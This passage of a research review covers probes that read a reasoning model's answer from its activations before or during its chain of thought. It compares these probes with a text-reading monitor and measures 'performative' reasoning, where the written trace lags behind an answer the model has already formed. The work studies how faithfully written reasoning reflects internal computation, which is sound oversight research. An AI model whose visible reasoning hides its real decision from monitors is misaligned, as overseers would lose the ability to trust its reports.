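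*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a later version that passes each token's activations through a small neural network, then uses several pairs of q and v and adds up their scores. It also describes a way to update the score during generation with little compute. The numerator and denominator of the weighted average are both running sums, so each new token only adds a term to each.

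Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes to predict which of four options a reasoning model would choose. They trained on prefixes of the text that ended at a randomly chosen token, so that one probe could be used at any point. The probe can be applied at the end of the prompt to predict the answer before the model starts reasoning, and then to longer prefixes to track how the prediction changes during the reasoning.

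### Translating a state into an answer token

Xu and colleagues' probe reads one token at a time, as Cox and colleagues' does, but it uses the model's own output layer. That layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix, L, to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older technique, the logit lens, applies L directly to vectors from earlier layers to find which tokens they are closest to. This often works poorly because L fits the form vectors take at the end of the network.

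Xu and colleagues therefore trained a small adapter to translate an earlier vector, h, before applying L:

h̃ = GELU(hA)B

P = softmax(h̃L)

The matrix A compresses h to 256 numbers. The adapter then applies GELU, a simple curved function, to each number, which lets it learn patterns that a weighted sum can't represent. The matrix B expands the result to the size of h, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers trained A and B separately for each layer and left L unchanged. To predict final answers, they used 20 tokens that cover the possible answers to all their tasks. They trained on up to 4,000 problems per task and used a separate development set to decide when to stop.

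An adapter has far more weights than the other probes. The difference of means has one weight for each entry in the activation vector. An attention probe for four options has five per entry, if it uses one q and a separate v for each option. The adapter has 512 per entry, so some of its success could come from computation that it does itself.

Xu and colleagues' adapter also has a harder target than Cox and colleagues' probe, which predicts "plausible" whichever letter stands for it. On multiple-choice questions, the adapter has to predict the letter, as do Boppana and colleagues' probes. Suppose a model has worked out that the answer is nitrogen but hasn't yet connected nitrogen with option (C). A probe for the letter would fail, even though the model has an early answer in a reasonable sense.

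### Why the end of the prompt is easier to read

Boppana and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes that read one token at a time. For DeepSeek-R1 on a broad set of exam questions, the best linear probe was 31.9% accurate, barely better than the 28% expected by chance. The best attention probe reached 88.0%. Both figures are averages over positions throughout the text. The poor linear result is puzzling because Cox and colleagues' linear probes did so well.

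A linear probe works here partly because Cox and colleagues always read the same token in the same place. Every prompt ends with the same words and a colon, so the activations there differ mainly because the questions differ. In the middle of a long chain of thought, the current token might be "the", a digit or "Wait", and the activations vary a great deal with the token and what is likely to follow it. A linear probe trained on all these positions needs a single direction that indicates the answer at every one.

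*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* gives some evidence that directions don't carry over between positions. The researchers found a direction using the last token of each text, then applied it to every token and took the highest score. This did worse than reading the last token alone. They point out that the earlier tokens have their own class means and spread, so a direction fitted to them would be different.

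A model also doesn't need to store the answer at every token, because attention lets later tokens retrieve it from earlier ones. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports that models from three families encode whether each option is correct in their activations at the delimiter after that option, and again at a few final tokens. A linear probe on a random token in the reasoning would usually miss both places, but an attention probe could learn to give them most of the weight.

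The gap between 31.9% and 88.0% may still be exaggerated, because Boppana and colleagues trained the linear probe with the settings that had worked best for the attention probe. Such settings can matter a lot. The attention probe itself fell to about 25.5% when they made the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) 100 times smaller. For a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, probes at a few layers could read the answer early, but probes at most layers failed. The researchers say unstable training may have caused this. A difference-of-means probe can't fail this way because it only requires computing two averages.

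### What the probe direction seems to encode

A probe's direction is a vector of the same size as the activations, so researchers can apply the logit lens to it too. Cox and colleagues did this for every model and task. They removed tokens that contained anything other than letters, then listed the five nearest words in each of the "yes" and "no" directions.

Many of the words nearest to an answer's direction fit that answer. For Qwen 2.5 3B on anachronisms, the words nearest to the "yes, this contains an anachronism" direction included "impossible", "Impossible", "imposs" and "Madness". For Qwen 2.5 1.5B on social norms, the five words nearest to the "no" direction were "unacceptable", "incompatible", "prohibited", "inappropriate" and "denied". On logical deduction, the same model's "no" direction was close to "contradictory" and "conflicting".

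Cox and colleagues conclude that the probes found general concepts rather than something like "my answer is (A)". They argue that a model is unlikely to have a feature for the implausibility of one sentence about Lionel Messi, but could well have one for implausibility in general. If that feature is active after a question about whether a sentence is plausible, an observer can infer the model's answer.

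The word lists support this only for some of the probes. On anachronisms, Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest AUC of all, which rounds to 1.000, but the words nearest to its "yes" direction were fragments such as "alic", "fold" and "unami". "Smartphone" was close to its "no" direction, though it would fit better with "yes". This is only weak evidence against the probe, because the logit lens is unreliable for vectors from earlier layers. The "impossible" result is probably not a coincidence, since a random direction would hardly ever have three forms of the same relevant word among its five nearest.

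If the authors are right, the early answer on these tasks is a judgement about the sentence, which the model still has to turn into a choice of option. This interpretation can be tested on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where "impossible" is near the "yes" direction on anachronisms and near the "no" direction on sports. If both probes found the same concept, the anachronism probe with its sign reversed should predict the model's answers about sports better than chance.

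## Which tasks and models show an early answer

Cox and colleagues could read a model's answers about anachronisms almost perfectly from its activations at the end of the prompt, but their probes did much worse on logical deduction. Other researchers have found a similar divide on other tasks and in much larger models. Answers the model can recall are often readable before it starts reasoning, while those it has to compute in several steps usually aren't, even when every step is easy.

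### Recall questions

Boppana and colleagues compared two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, an exam benchmark that covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which tend to need several steps. The researchers trained attention probes on MMLU questions, then tested them on 528 other MMLU questions and, without retraining, on 157 GPQA-Diamond questions.

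They used three methods to predict the model's final answer at each point in its reasoning. The probe used the activations. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose a letter at once. In the third method, they gave the question and the reasoning so far to a monitor, a second language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and asked which option the first model was heading towards. They told the monitor not to solve the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

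On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer far better than chance from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, the best probes were better than chance even at tokens in the question.

One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. Before R1 had written anything, the probe gave one option a probability of over 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

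Many MMLU questions, though fewer than half, are like this one. In 215 of R1's 522 chains of thought (41%), the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from start to finish. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figure was 124 of 514 (24%). So although the probe's average accuracy at the start is high, there is a good deal of variation between questions.

On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering started much lower, and all three methods improved gradually together. R1 still showed some early signal. At the start of its reasoning, at least one of the probe and the forced answer matched its final answer on about 60% of the questions, compared with 44% for two independent random guesses.

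### Measuring the gap between the probe and the text

To put a number on this contrast, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved. They divided the reasoning into 5% steps, fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and took the difference between the two slopes at each step. The average difference is their performativity rate:

performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

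Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 during the reasoning, while the monitor's rises from 0.30 to 0.95. If the whole chain of thought has length 1, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.65, and the rate is the difference between them, 0.50. The text gradually reveals an answer that the probe could usually read from the activations at the start. If both accuracies rise from 0.30 to 0.95, the rate is 0.

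With the probe, the rate for R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. Forced answering gave a similar pattern. R1's rate was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS's was 0.334 on MMLU and 0.185 on GPQA-Diamond.

The probe can be more accurate than the monitor even when the rate is near zero. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead throughout, the slopes would match and the rate would be 0. The rate also depends on the monitor's instructions, which favored "N/A" over an early guess. A monitor instructed to guess sooner might have found more of the answers early and narrowed the gap. But the instructions were the same for both benchmarks, so they can't easily explain why R1's rate was about 35 times higher on MMLU.

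The GPT-OSS result on GPQA-Diamond is harder to interpret. Its probe, trained on MMLU, averaged only 50.7% accuracy over the whole chain of thought, compared with 67.8% for R1's. When the probe and forced answering disagreed, forced answering was right more often, so the probe probably missed some of what the model had computed. Since forced answering also gave a rate well above zero, GPT-OSS seems to compute its answer before its text shows it on some of these hard questions.

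### Larger models have earlier answers

If an answer is readable early because the model recalls it, models that know more should show early answers more often. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU with four smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. The table gives the accuracy of each model's best probe, averaged over all positions in the reasoning.

| Parameters | Probe accuracy |
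|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.8% |
| 32 billion | 73.4% |
| 671 billion (R1 itself) | 88.0% |

For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. For R1, it was soon high and then levelled off. The three models in between had similar curves. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the largest model has probably memorised the answers or can easily recall them, while the smaller ones have to work more of them out in the text.

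These models differ in more than size. R1 learned its reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, while the smaller models learned by imitation. The researchers also tuned the probe settings on R1 and reused most of them for the other models, where training was sometimes unstable. A small model that often guesses will also have less predictable answers, however early it forms them. The trend is plausible, but five models are too few to separate these causes.

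*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a 2026 study, used the logit lens to follow the answer through the layers of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the larger models, the answer seemed to form mainly in the later layers, and the time it formed seemed less closely tied to when it appeared in the text than in the smaller ones.

### Twelve tasks, from recall to counting

GPQA-Diamond questions are harder than MMLU questions and also take more steps, so comparing the two benchmarks can't tell us which difference matters. Xu and colleagues covered a wider range with 12 tasks in three groups:

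- **Knowledge and reading:** CommonsenseQA, MMLU, GPQA and QuALITY, which asks about passages from stories and articles.
- **Maths and logic in words:** three sets of maths problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME), mystery-style stories (MuSR) and logic puzzles about who lives in which house (Zebra).
- **Explicit step-by-step computation:** Parity, Cycle and Subsum, which the researchers generated themselves.

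In Parity, the model must decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence of 5 to 100 digits. In Cycle, it gets a list of up to 100 arrows between points and must decide whether a path leads from one point to another. In Subsum, it must find the last digit of the largest sum it can make from a list without using two neighbouring numbers.

Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length or answer directly, and a smaller model that they made by training Qwen2.5-7B on all 12 tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model's chains of thought averaged about 1,300 characters, compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B. Because the smaller model was trained on these tasks, the researchers treat it as an upper bound on how far ahead a model might plan.

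On Parity, Cycle and Subsum, their probes were close to chance at the start of the reasoning for both models. On Parity, they also probed the activations after the model had counted each of the last few digits. The trained model's probe gave the final answer an average probability of 0.51 with one digit left to count and 0.97 after the last digit. For Qwen3-32B, the probability rose from 0.51 to 0.94.

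This jump is striking because the last digit was already in the prompt. At the previous digit, a model that had tracked the count would have needed only the last digit to get the answer. In the paper's two sample sequences, the digit to be counted makes up 44% and 64% of the digits. If that is typical, the final answer is hard to predict from the count so far without the last digit, and the probe found no sign that the model had used that digit early.

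On knowledge questions, the probes found an early signal. This signal was usually less accurate than the model's direct answer, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the activations contain only a rough impression of the answer, formed by matching patterns in the question rather than by reasoning in advance.

The gap may also arise because a model told to answer directly has to produce the answer in its next few tokens, while a model about to reason needs only an opening such as "Okay, let's see" and may not yet have worked out an answer it could give at once if asked. The adapter also reads only one token at a time. Boppana and colleagues' attention probe can use every token so far, but its results are mixed. When it disagreed with forced answering at the start of MMLU questions, forced answering was right more often for R1 and the probe was for GPT-OSS.

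Xu and colleagues also counted how often the early signal was strong enough to skip the rest of the reasoning. They let the model write five tokens, then had it answer directly if the adapter was confident. To meet their confidence threshold, the adapter had to give one of four options about 94% probability if the other three were equally likely.

Qwen3-32B passed this threshold on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU, 3.2% of QuALITY and 1.2% of GPQA. It passed on 0.2% of the MuSR stories and on none of the maths, Zebra, Parity, Cycle or Subsum questions. Skipping the reasoning in these cases lowered accuracy across all the tasks by only 0.03 percentage points, so the confident early answers were nearly as accurate as the reasoned ones.

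The tasks fall in the order we would expect, except for QuALITY. Qwen3-32B answers 92.6% of QuALITY questions correctly without reasoning, more than on any other task, but its early signal on them was rarely confident. The model trained on the tasks passed the threshold on 55.6% of QuALITY questions. How readable an early answer is therefore depends on the model's training as well as on whether the model needs to reason.

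The 12.4% for MMLU is also far below the 41% of R1's chains of thought in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. R1 is about 20 times as large as Qwen3-32B, and its attention probe could use the whole prompt. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the reasoning itself. For the trained model, the adapter's top five guesses included the actual token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy was lower for later tokens. The probe predicted the total length of the reasoning well only on Parity and Subsum. On those tasks, longer inputs lead to longer reasoning, so the probe could succeed just by detecting the question's length. On Cycle, the length of the reasoning depends on the path between the two points, and the probe predicted it poorly.

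Maths problems without a fixed procedure may fall between recall and counting. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS 20B goes through provisional answers until it settles on one. When the model attempted the same problem twice, the median overlap between the two sets of provisional answers was 71%. So the question seems to influence which answers the model considers, even before it has chosen one.

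### Why a single pass struggles with counting

One short Parity question is whether 7 appears an even or odd number of times in 7 1 7 7 0 7. We can answer it by reading from left to right and tracking whether the count so far is even or odd.

| Digit | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count so far | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even |

The answer is "even". Changing the 0 to a 7, or any of the 7s to another digit, would make it "odd". If we knew every digit but one, and that one was equally likely to be a 7 or not, we could only guess. A rough impression of the sequence is therefore useless. A rough impression is much more useful for the question about Mbappé, because the name and the phrase each suggest soccer.

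Each entry in the table depends on the one before it, so each needs a higher layer. Qwen3-32B has only 64 layers, so it cannot count 100 digits this way in a single pass, though it can if it writes down the count as it goes. Xu and colleagues cite theoretical work arguing that transformers (the type of network behind these models) can't carry out many dependent steps in one pass.

Depth can't be the whole explanation for Parity. Limited depth rules out some methods, but a model could still learn a shallower one in training. It could work out whether each pair of digits contains an even or odd number of 7s, then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on, which takes only seven rounds for 100 digits. Qwen3-32B evidently hasn't learned a method like this, since it gets 46.8% of Parity questions right without reasoning and 80.9% with it, where guessing gives 50%.

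### Two-step sums and a changed conclusion

Two-step arithmetic is a better test of whether difficulty or the number of steps matters, because the models find it easy. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models problems in which every value was a single digit, such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out the solution: copy the equations, work out B=5, substitute it to get A=1+5, and answer A=6. The models solved nearly every problem.

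To find when each variable became readable, the researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems and tested the probes on 2,000. They counted a variable as readable at the first token where a probe at any layer was more than 90% accurate.

In the 2024 version, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B predicted the value of B, which takes one addition to compute, with 99.7% accuracy before the reasoning began. Their accuracy was only 54.7% for A, which takes two additions. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models solve one-step subproblems before the chain of thought and do longer calculations while writing it.

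In the version published at the computational linguistics conference EACL, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) instead concluded that the model had not derived an answer when it first read the problem, and that it computed even the one-step results while writing. For the same model and type of problem, accuracy before the reasoning was now 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A.

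The likely reason is a new rule for splitting the data. In the published version, if "2+3" appears in a training problem, it can't appear in any test problem. The only such rule the earlier version describes is that no two problems can be identical. There are 110 ways to add or subtract two single digits and get a single digit, so with 10,000 training problems, a probe would have seen each one about 90 times. It could have learned that activations for "2+3" go with the label 5, whether or not the model had done the addition. Under the new rule, a probe tested on "2+3" has to have learned to recognise 5 from other sums, such as "1+4".

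The new rule also reversed the finding about irrelevant variables. Some problems included an equation irrelevant to the question. In the earlier version, the probes read the value of its variable with 99.1% accuracy before the reasoning, and the researchers suggested that the model first calculates everything and then ignores what it doesn't need. In the published version, accuracy was 43.7%, and the researchers suggested that the model may skip unnecessary calculations.

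The published results for A are clearly negative. Five of the nine models had the same accuracy, 17.8%, which suggests that their probes always predicted the most common digit. Each score is the best from any layer at any token before the reasoning, and choosing the best layer could only have raised it.

The results for B are less clear. The probes were right 50.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The models may complete some one-step sums early, or narrow down the possible results without settling on one. "Not derived an answer" therefore seems too strong for B, as "solved" was in the earlier version.

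Both versions also used activation patching to test whether activations in the prompt affect the answer. The researchers run the model on one problem, save some of its activations, and insert them while the model works on another. If the answer changes to that of the first problem, those activations influenced it.

In the 2024 version, they replaced the activations at the end of B's equation, where B had seemed readable, with those from a problem with a different last number. The model's answer changed every time when it then wrote its own reasoning, but never when it had to continue from the original reasoning. They concluded that the early result affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

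It isn't clear, however, that an early result was responsible. The replaced activations included those at the last number, the 3 in "B=2+3", so the patch may have changed which number the model copied into its reasoning. The model would then have reached the new answer without having added anything in advance. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge in the published version that activations contain mixed information, including features of the input text.

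The published version fixed the text up to the token of interest and patched one equation at a time, four layers at once. For Qwen2.5-7B, patching B's equation in the prompt had almost no effect on the value the model then wrote for B, but patching the copy of that equation in the reasoning changed it. In model families other than Qwen, patching the prompt had a weak effect. Because the model could read "2+3" again in the fixed text, these results show that it used the copy when it had one, but they don't rule out a partial result in the prompt's activations.

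The probes can't read A, even though two additions should easily fit into the depth of these models. A model may learn to add only in certain layers. By the time B is available, the activations have passed those layers, and the later ones can't do the second addition. Writing "B=5" makes the result available from the first layer. If training lets the models write out the first addition, it also gives them little pressure to learn to do both in one pass.

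This result helps separate a task's difficulty from the number of steps it takes. GPQA-Diamond questions are hard, but these sums are so easy that the models almost never fail, and the final answer still isn't readable early. Kudo and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain why their findings differ from Cox's on sports questions, which a model can answer from factual or common-sense knowledge without reasoning.

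Han and colleagues found the same thing in a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. Their DecisionDepth task consists of artificial two-step puzzles, such as following a chain of rules to one of several candidates. The model solved 98.7% of the puzzles with reasoning. At the prompt, a probe identified the final answer 17.8% of the time, while chance was 18.0%. The probe's accuracy was still 18.1% halfway through the reasoning and reached 56.9% just before the answer line.

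Not all arithmetic fits this pattern. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, answers forced at the prompt were often correct, but accuracy fell once the reasoning was under way. So a model can have an early answer on a task with a step-by-step method, but it may lose that answer as it reasons.

### The results side by side

The studies used different probes and measures, so each score in the table should be compared with the chance level in its row, not directly with other scores. Tasks that need more computation are further down.

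| Task | Model | Position read | Result | Chance level | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Five models, 1.5–9 billion parameters | Last prompt token | AUC 0.996 on average | 0.5 | Cox and colleagues |
| MMLU | DeepSeek-R1 | Average over the reasoning | 88.0% accuracy | 28% | Boppana and colleagues |
| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | Average over the reasoning | 67.8% accuracy | About 25% | Boppana and colleagues |
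| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS 120B | Average over the reasoning | 50.7% accuracy | About 25% | Boppana and colleagues |
| Logical deduction | Five models, 1.5–9 billion parameters | Last prompt token | AUC 0.748 on average | 0.5 | Cox and colleagues |
| One-step sum (B) | Qwen2.5-7B | Best token before the reasoning | 50.5% accuracy | At least 10% | Kudo and colleagues |
| Two-step sum (A) | Qwen2.5-7B | Best token before the reasoning | 17.9% accuracy | About 18% | Kudo and colleagues |
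| DecisionDepth | Qwen3.5-4B | Prompt | 17.8% accuracy | 18.0% | Han and colleagues |
| Cycle | Qwen3-32B | First tokens of the reasoning | Near chance | 50% | Xu and colleagues |
| Subsum | Qwen3-32B | First tokens of the reasoning | Near chance | 10% | Xu and colleagues |
| Parity | Qwen2.5-7B trained on the tasks | With one digit left to count | Probability 0.51 | 0.5 | Xu and colleagues |

The three rows from Boppana and colleagues are averages over the whole reasoning, including late positions where the answer is easy to read, so they overstate how much is readable at the start. The MMLU row is still evidence of an early answer, because a probe that began near chance and improved steadily would have a much lower average.

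### Models that outsiders can't probe

All the models in the table have open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them and save their activations. Most have fewer than 35 billion parameters. The two largest, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, date from 2025, and the newest, Qwen3.5-4B, is one of the smallest. None is a frontier model of late 2026, and no one appears to have published a comparable result for one.

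The main obstacle is that the developers of the strongest models keep the weights private. Without the weights, outside researchers can't obtain activations, so they can't train a probe or check a developer's claims about one. They may be able to use forced answering if the developer lets them cut off the reasoning, but that only shows what the model would answer at that point. The developers can train probes on their own models, and Google has already done so on Gemini for other purposes.

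It's hard to predict the results for stronger models. The trend with size suggests that a stronger model would have an early answer to more of the questions in MMLU, and perhaps to many in GPQA-Diamond. It might also do more steps in one forward pass, so even the answers to two-step sums could be readable before it writes anything. But people also give stronger models harder problems, and on a proof or a long programming task, the model may have as little of the answer at the start as Qwen3-32B has on Parity.

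## Ruling out other explanations of a high probe score

A probe applied at the end of the prompt can score well even if the model has not reached an answer. The probe may compute the answer itself, or respond to a word in the question that hints at the answer. It may also predict the correct answer rather than the one the model will give. Probes applied during the reasoning may also detect the word the model is about to write. Researchers have tests for all of these, though some of the tests are weaker than they appear.

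### When the probe does the work itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's success comes from its own ability to learn. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gave each distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its label.

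A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Because the network could memorise arbitrary labels so well, its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

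A random-label control only works if the labels follow a rule that carries over to the test data. Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it was 28.2% accurate, which is about chance. They took this as evidence that their real probe, which was 88.0% accurate, was reading out the answer rather than computing it. But if each question gets its own random label, nothing a probe learns from the training questions can help it with new ones, however powerful it is. The control could then catch a mistake such as putting the same question in both the training and test sets, but not a probe that solves the questions itself.

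For the sports questions, a better control would give each athlete a random label, so that, for example, every sentence about Mbappé is labelled "yes". If a probe did well on new sentences about the same athletes, that would show it can recognise a name and memorise its label.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from the reasoning to predict whether inserting an activation will let the model succeed. The model succeeds more often with activations from some positions than others, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 original probes had a higher AUC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

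Pimentel and colleagues criticise control tasks because the best possible model for Hewitt and Liang's control is a pure memoriser, which guesses the most common label for any word it hasn't seen. A probe that does badly on this control could therefore still be good at computing the labels itself. Selectivity can also be misleadingly low. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked through prompts was 74.5% accurate on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. The count rises with the complexity of the probe or the number of examples it needs, so memorising makes the score worse.

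Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, compared layers instead. They had Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers, such as 327+471, and probed the activations at the last token before the answer. In the final layers, a probe consisting of a small neural network could predict the first digit of the correct sum with more than 90% accuracy. At layer 5, similar probes could read each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy but could not yet read the sum. A probe that did the addition itself should have succeeded at layer 5 too. The layers in between must therefore have done at least part of the addition, though Sun and colleagues suggest that the probe may refine a partial, noisy result.

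This explanation is a minor concern for Cox and colleagues' simple difference-of-means probes but a serious one for larger probes, such as Xu and colleagues' adapter.

### When the probe finds the correct answer

A probe that finds the correct answer will also match the model's answer whenever the model is right. Sun and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which half of the model's answers were wrong. The best probes for the model's own first digit were about 92% accurate, and the best probes for the correct first digit were also above 90%. A probe that could find only the correct digit would have matched the model's output about half the time. So the activations must have contained both digits in readable form even when they differed, and the training labels determined which one the probe found.

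Han and colleagues trained probes to predict the final answers of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, at many points in its reasoning about multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On the 102 test questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

Cox and colleagues don't report results for wrong answers separately. On anachronisms, however, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right only 67.2% of the time after reasoning, yet the probe's AUC was 0.988. If half the sentences contain an anachronism, a probe that detected only whether one was present would predict the model's answers with an AUC of about 0.67 if the model's errors were evenly split between "yes" and "no", and about 0.80 if they all went the same way. The real probe did much better, so it was probably tracking the model's own answer rather than the correct one. However, some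 of the errors may be replies that the researchers couldn't parse, which would make the model look less accurate than it was.

The sports questions leave more doubt. Gemma 2 9B got 11% of them wrong, or about 55 of the 500 test questions. The probe could do poorly on those 55 and still have an overall AUC of 0.956, and a separate AUC for them would have a wide margin of error. Researchers who run this test should choose questions that the model often gets wrong.

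### When a cue in the question is enough

Most sentences in the anachronism task are about historical events, so one that mentions an iPhone probably contains an anachronism. A classifier could learn this from the word alone. The text baseline is meant to catch such cues, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence about a model's internal state only to the extent that it beats both this baseline and always guessing the most common label. Cox and colleagues don't report a text baseline, so we don't know how close a word-counting classifier could come to their near-perfect score on anachronisms.

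Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found that a text baseline explained nearly all of a modest early signal. They gave Qwen3-8B part of a group conversation and had it decide whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent. A probe on activations from before the reasoning predicted the model's decision with an AUC of 0.664 ± 0.034, compared with 0.631 ± 0.053 for a classifier on the text. The difference is no larger than either uncertainty. Without the text baseline, readers might have taken the probe's score as evidence of a weak early decision. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

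A text classifier can fail to find a cue that a better one would have found, so it is safer to design the questions so that no single word helps. Suppose we combine two athletes with two phrases:

| | went in studs up | shot a free throw |
|---|---|---|
| **Kylian Mbappé** | plausible | implausible |
| **LeBron James** | implausible | plausible |

Each name and each phrase appears once in a plausible sentence and once in an implausible one. If a classifier adds a number for the name to a number for the phrase, its AUC on these four sentences is 0.5, whatever the numbers are. This is because the two plausible totals have the same sum as the two implausible ones, so the totals for one group always lie between the totals for the other. A linear probe that separates the two groups must therefore use something the model computed by combining the name with the phrase, rather than a cue from either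 one alone. That could still be mere familiarity with the pair.

### When the probe reads the next name

Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. If the name is also the final answer, a probe for the final answer can succeed by detecting what the model is about to write. Han and colleagues saw signs of this on their DecisionDepth puzzles. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote the answer in its conclusion, a probe identified the answer 18.2% of the time, which is about chance. Its accuracy was 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, but fell to 38.9% two tokens afterwards. If the probe were reading a settled decision, its accuracy should not fall just after the model states that decision.

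The researchers looked for places where the next name and the final answer differ, to separate the two explanations. A model solving a DecisionDepth puzzle often discusses a wrong candidate before it reaches the right one. They took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, if the model had not yet named the right one. At this token they trained two probes of the same kind, one to predict the next candidate named and the other to predict the final answer. These tokens all lie inside the reasoning, so the experiment does not directly test probes at the end of the prompt.

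The two probes have different chance levels. If a puzzle has K candidates, guessing the final answer is right with probability 1/K. The next name is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that learned to avoid the right one could guess among the other K − 1. Han and colleagues subtract these chance levels and call the difference the emission gap:

Δ = [Acc(next name) − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [Acc(final answer) − average of 1/K]

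For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name had an accuracy of 0.966 (chance was 0.234), and the probe for the final answer had an accuracy of 0.221 (chance was 0.186). The next-name probe was 0.73 above chance and the final-answer probe was 0.035 above, and the reported gap between these margins is 0.696. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.867 and 0.240 and a gap of 0.575. The Qwen3.5-4B activations came from layer 32, its last layer, where a model has to be ready to produce its next token. But the next name was already readable at layer 20, with an accuracy of 0.906, and the final answer was close to chance at every layer tested.

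In an exploratory experiment, the researchers replaced the layer-20 activations just before one candidate's name with the activations just before another candidate's name. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the same text. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without replacement. At least on these puzzles, the name the model was about to write had little to do with its final answer.

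On MMLU, the order was reversed. For Qwen3-8B, Han and colleagues used attention probes that could read all the text so far, and tested them where the next option letter the model mentioned differed from its final answer. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat a baseline of always giving the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 23.0 points. Even before the model had mentioned any letter, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 40.2 points, so it wasn't just copying an answer from the text.

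The final answer stays the same throughout a chain of thought, while the next letter keeps changing and is harder to predict. These figures therefore don't show that the activations hold more information about the final answer than about the next letter. Even a predictor that always gave the single best letter for each question would get the next letter right only 57.7% of the time.

The puzzle and MMLU experiments also differed in the model, the tokens tested and the type of probe. The model is probably not the main reason for the reversal, because an exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU gave nearly the same result as Qwen3-8B. The task, the tokens or the probe could still explain it. Han and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by using the attention probe on the puzzles too, but the probes for the next name didn't train properly.

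The next word is less of a problem at the end of Cox and colleagues' prompts, because it will probably be the player's name whichever answer the model goes on to give. The worked examples in the prompt also encourage the model to give its reasons before its verdict. However, if the model is about to write that iPhones didn't exist in 1945, a probe could detect that sentence, which implies the answer. One check would be to train a second probe to predict the opening of the reasoning, then test whether the answer probe still works among replies that open in the same way.

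### What a failed probe shows

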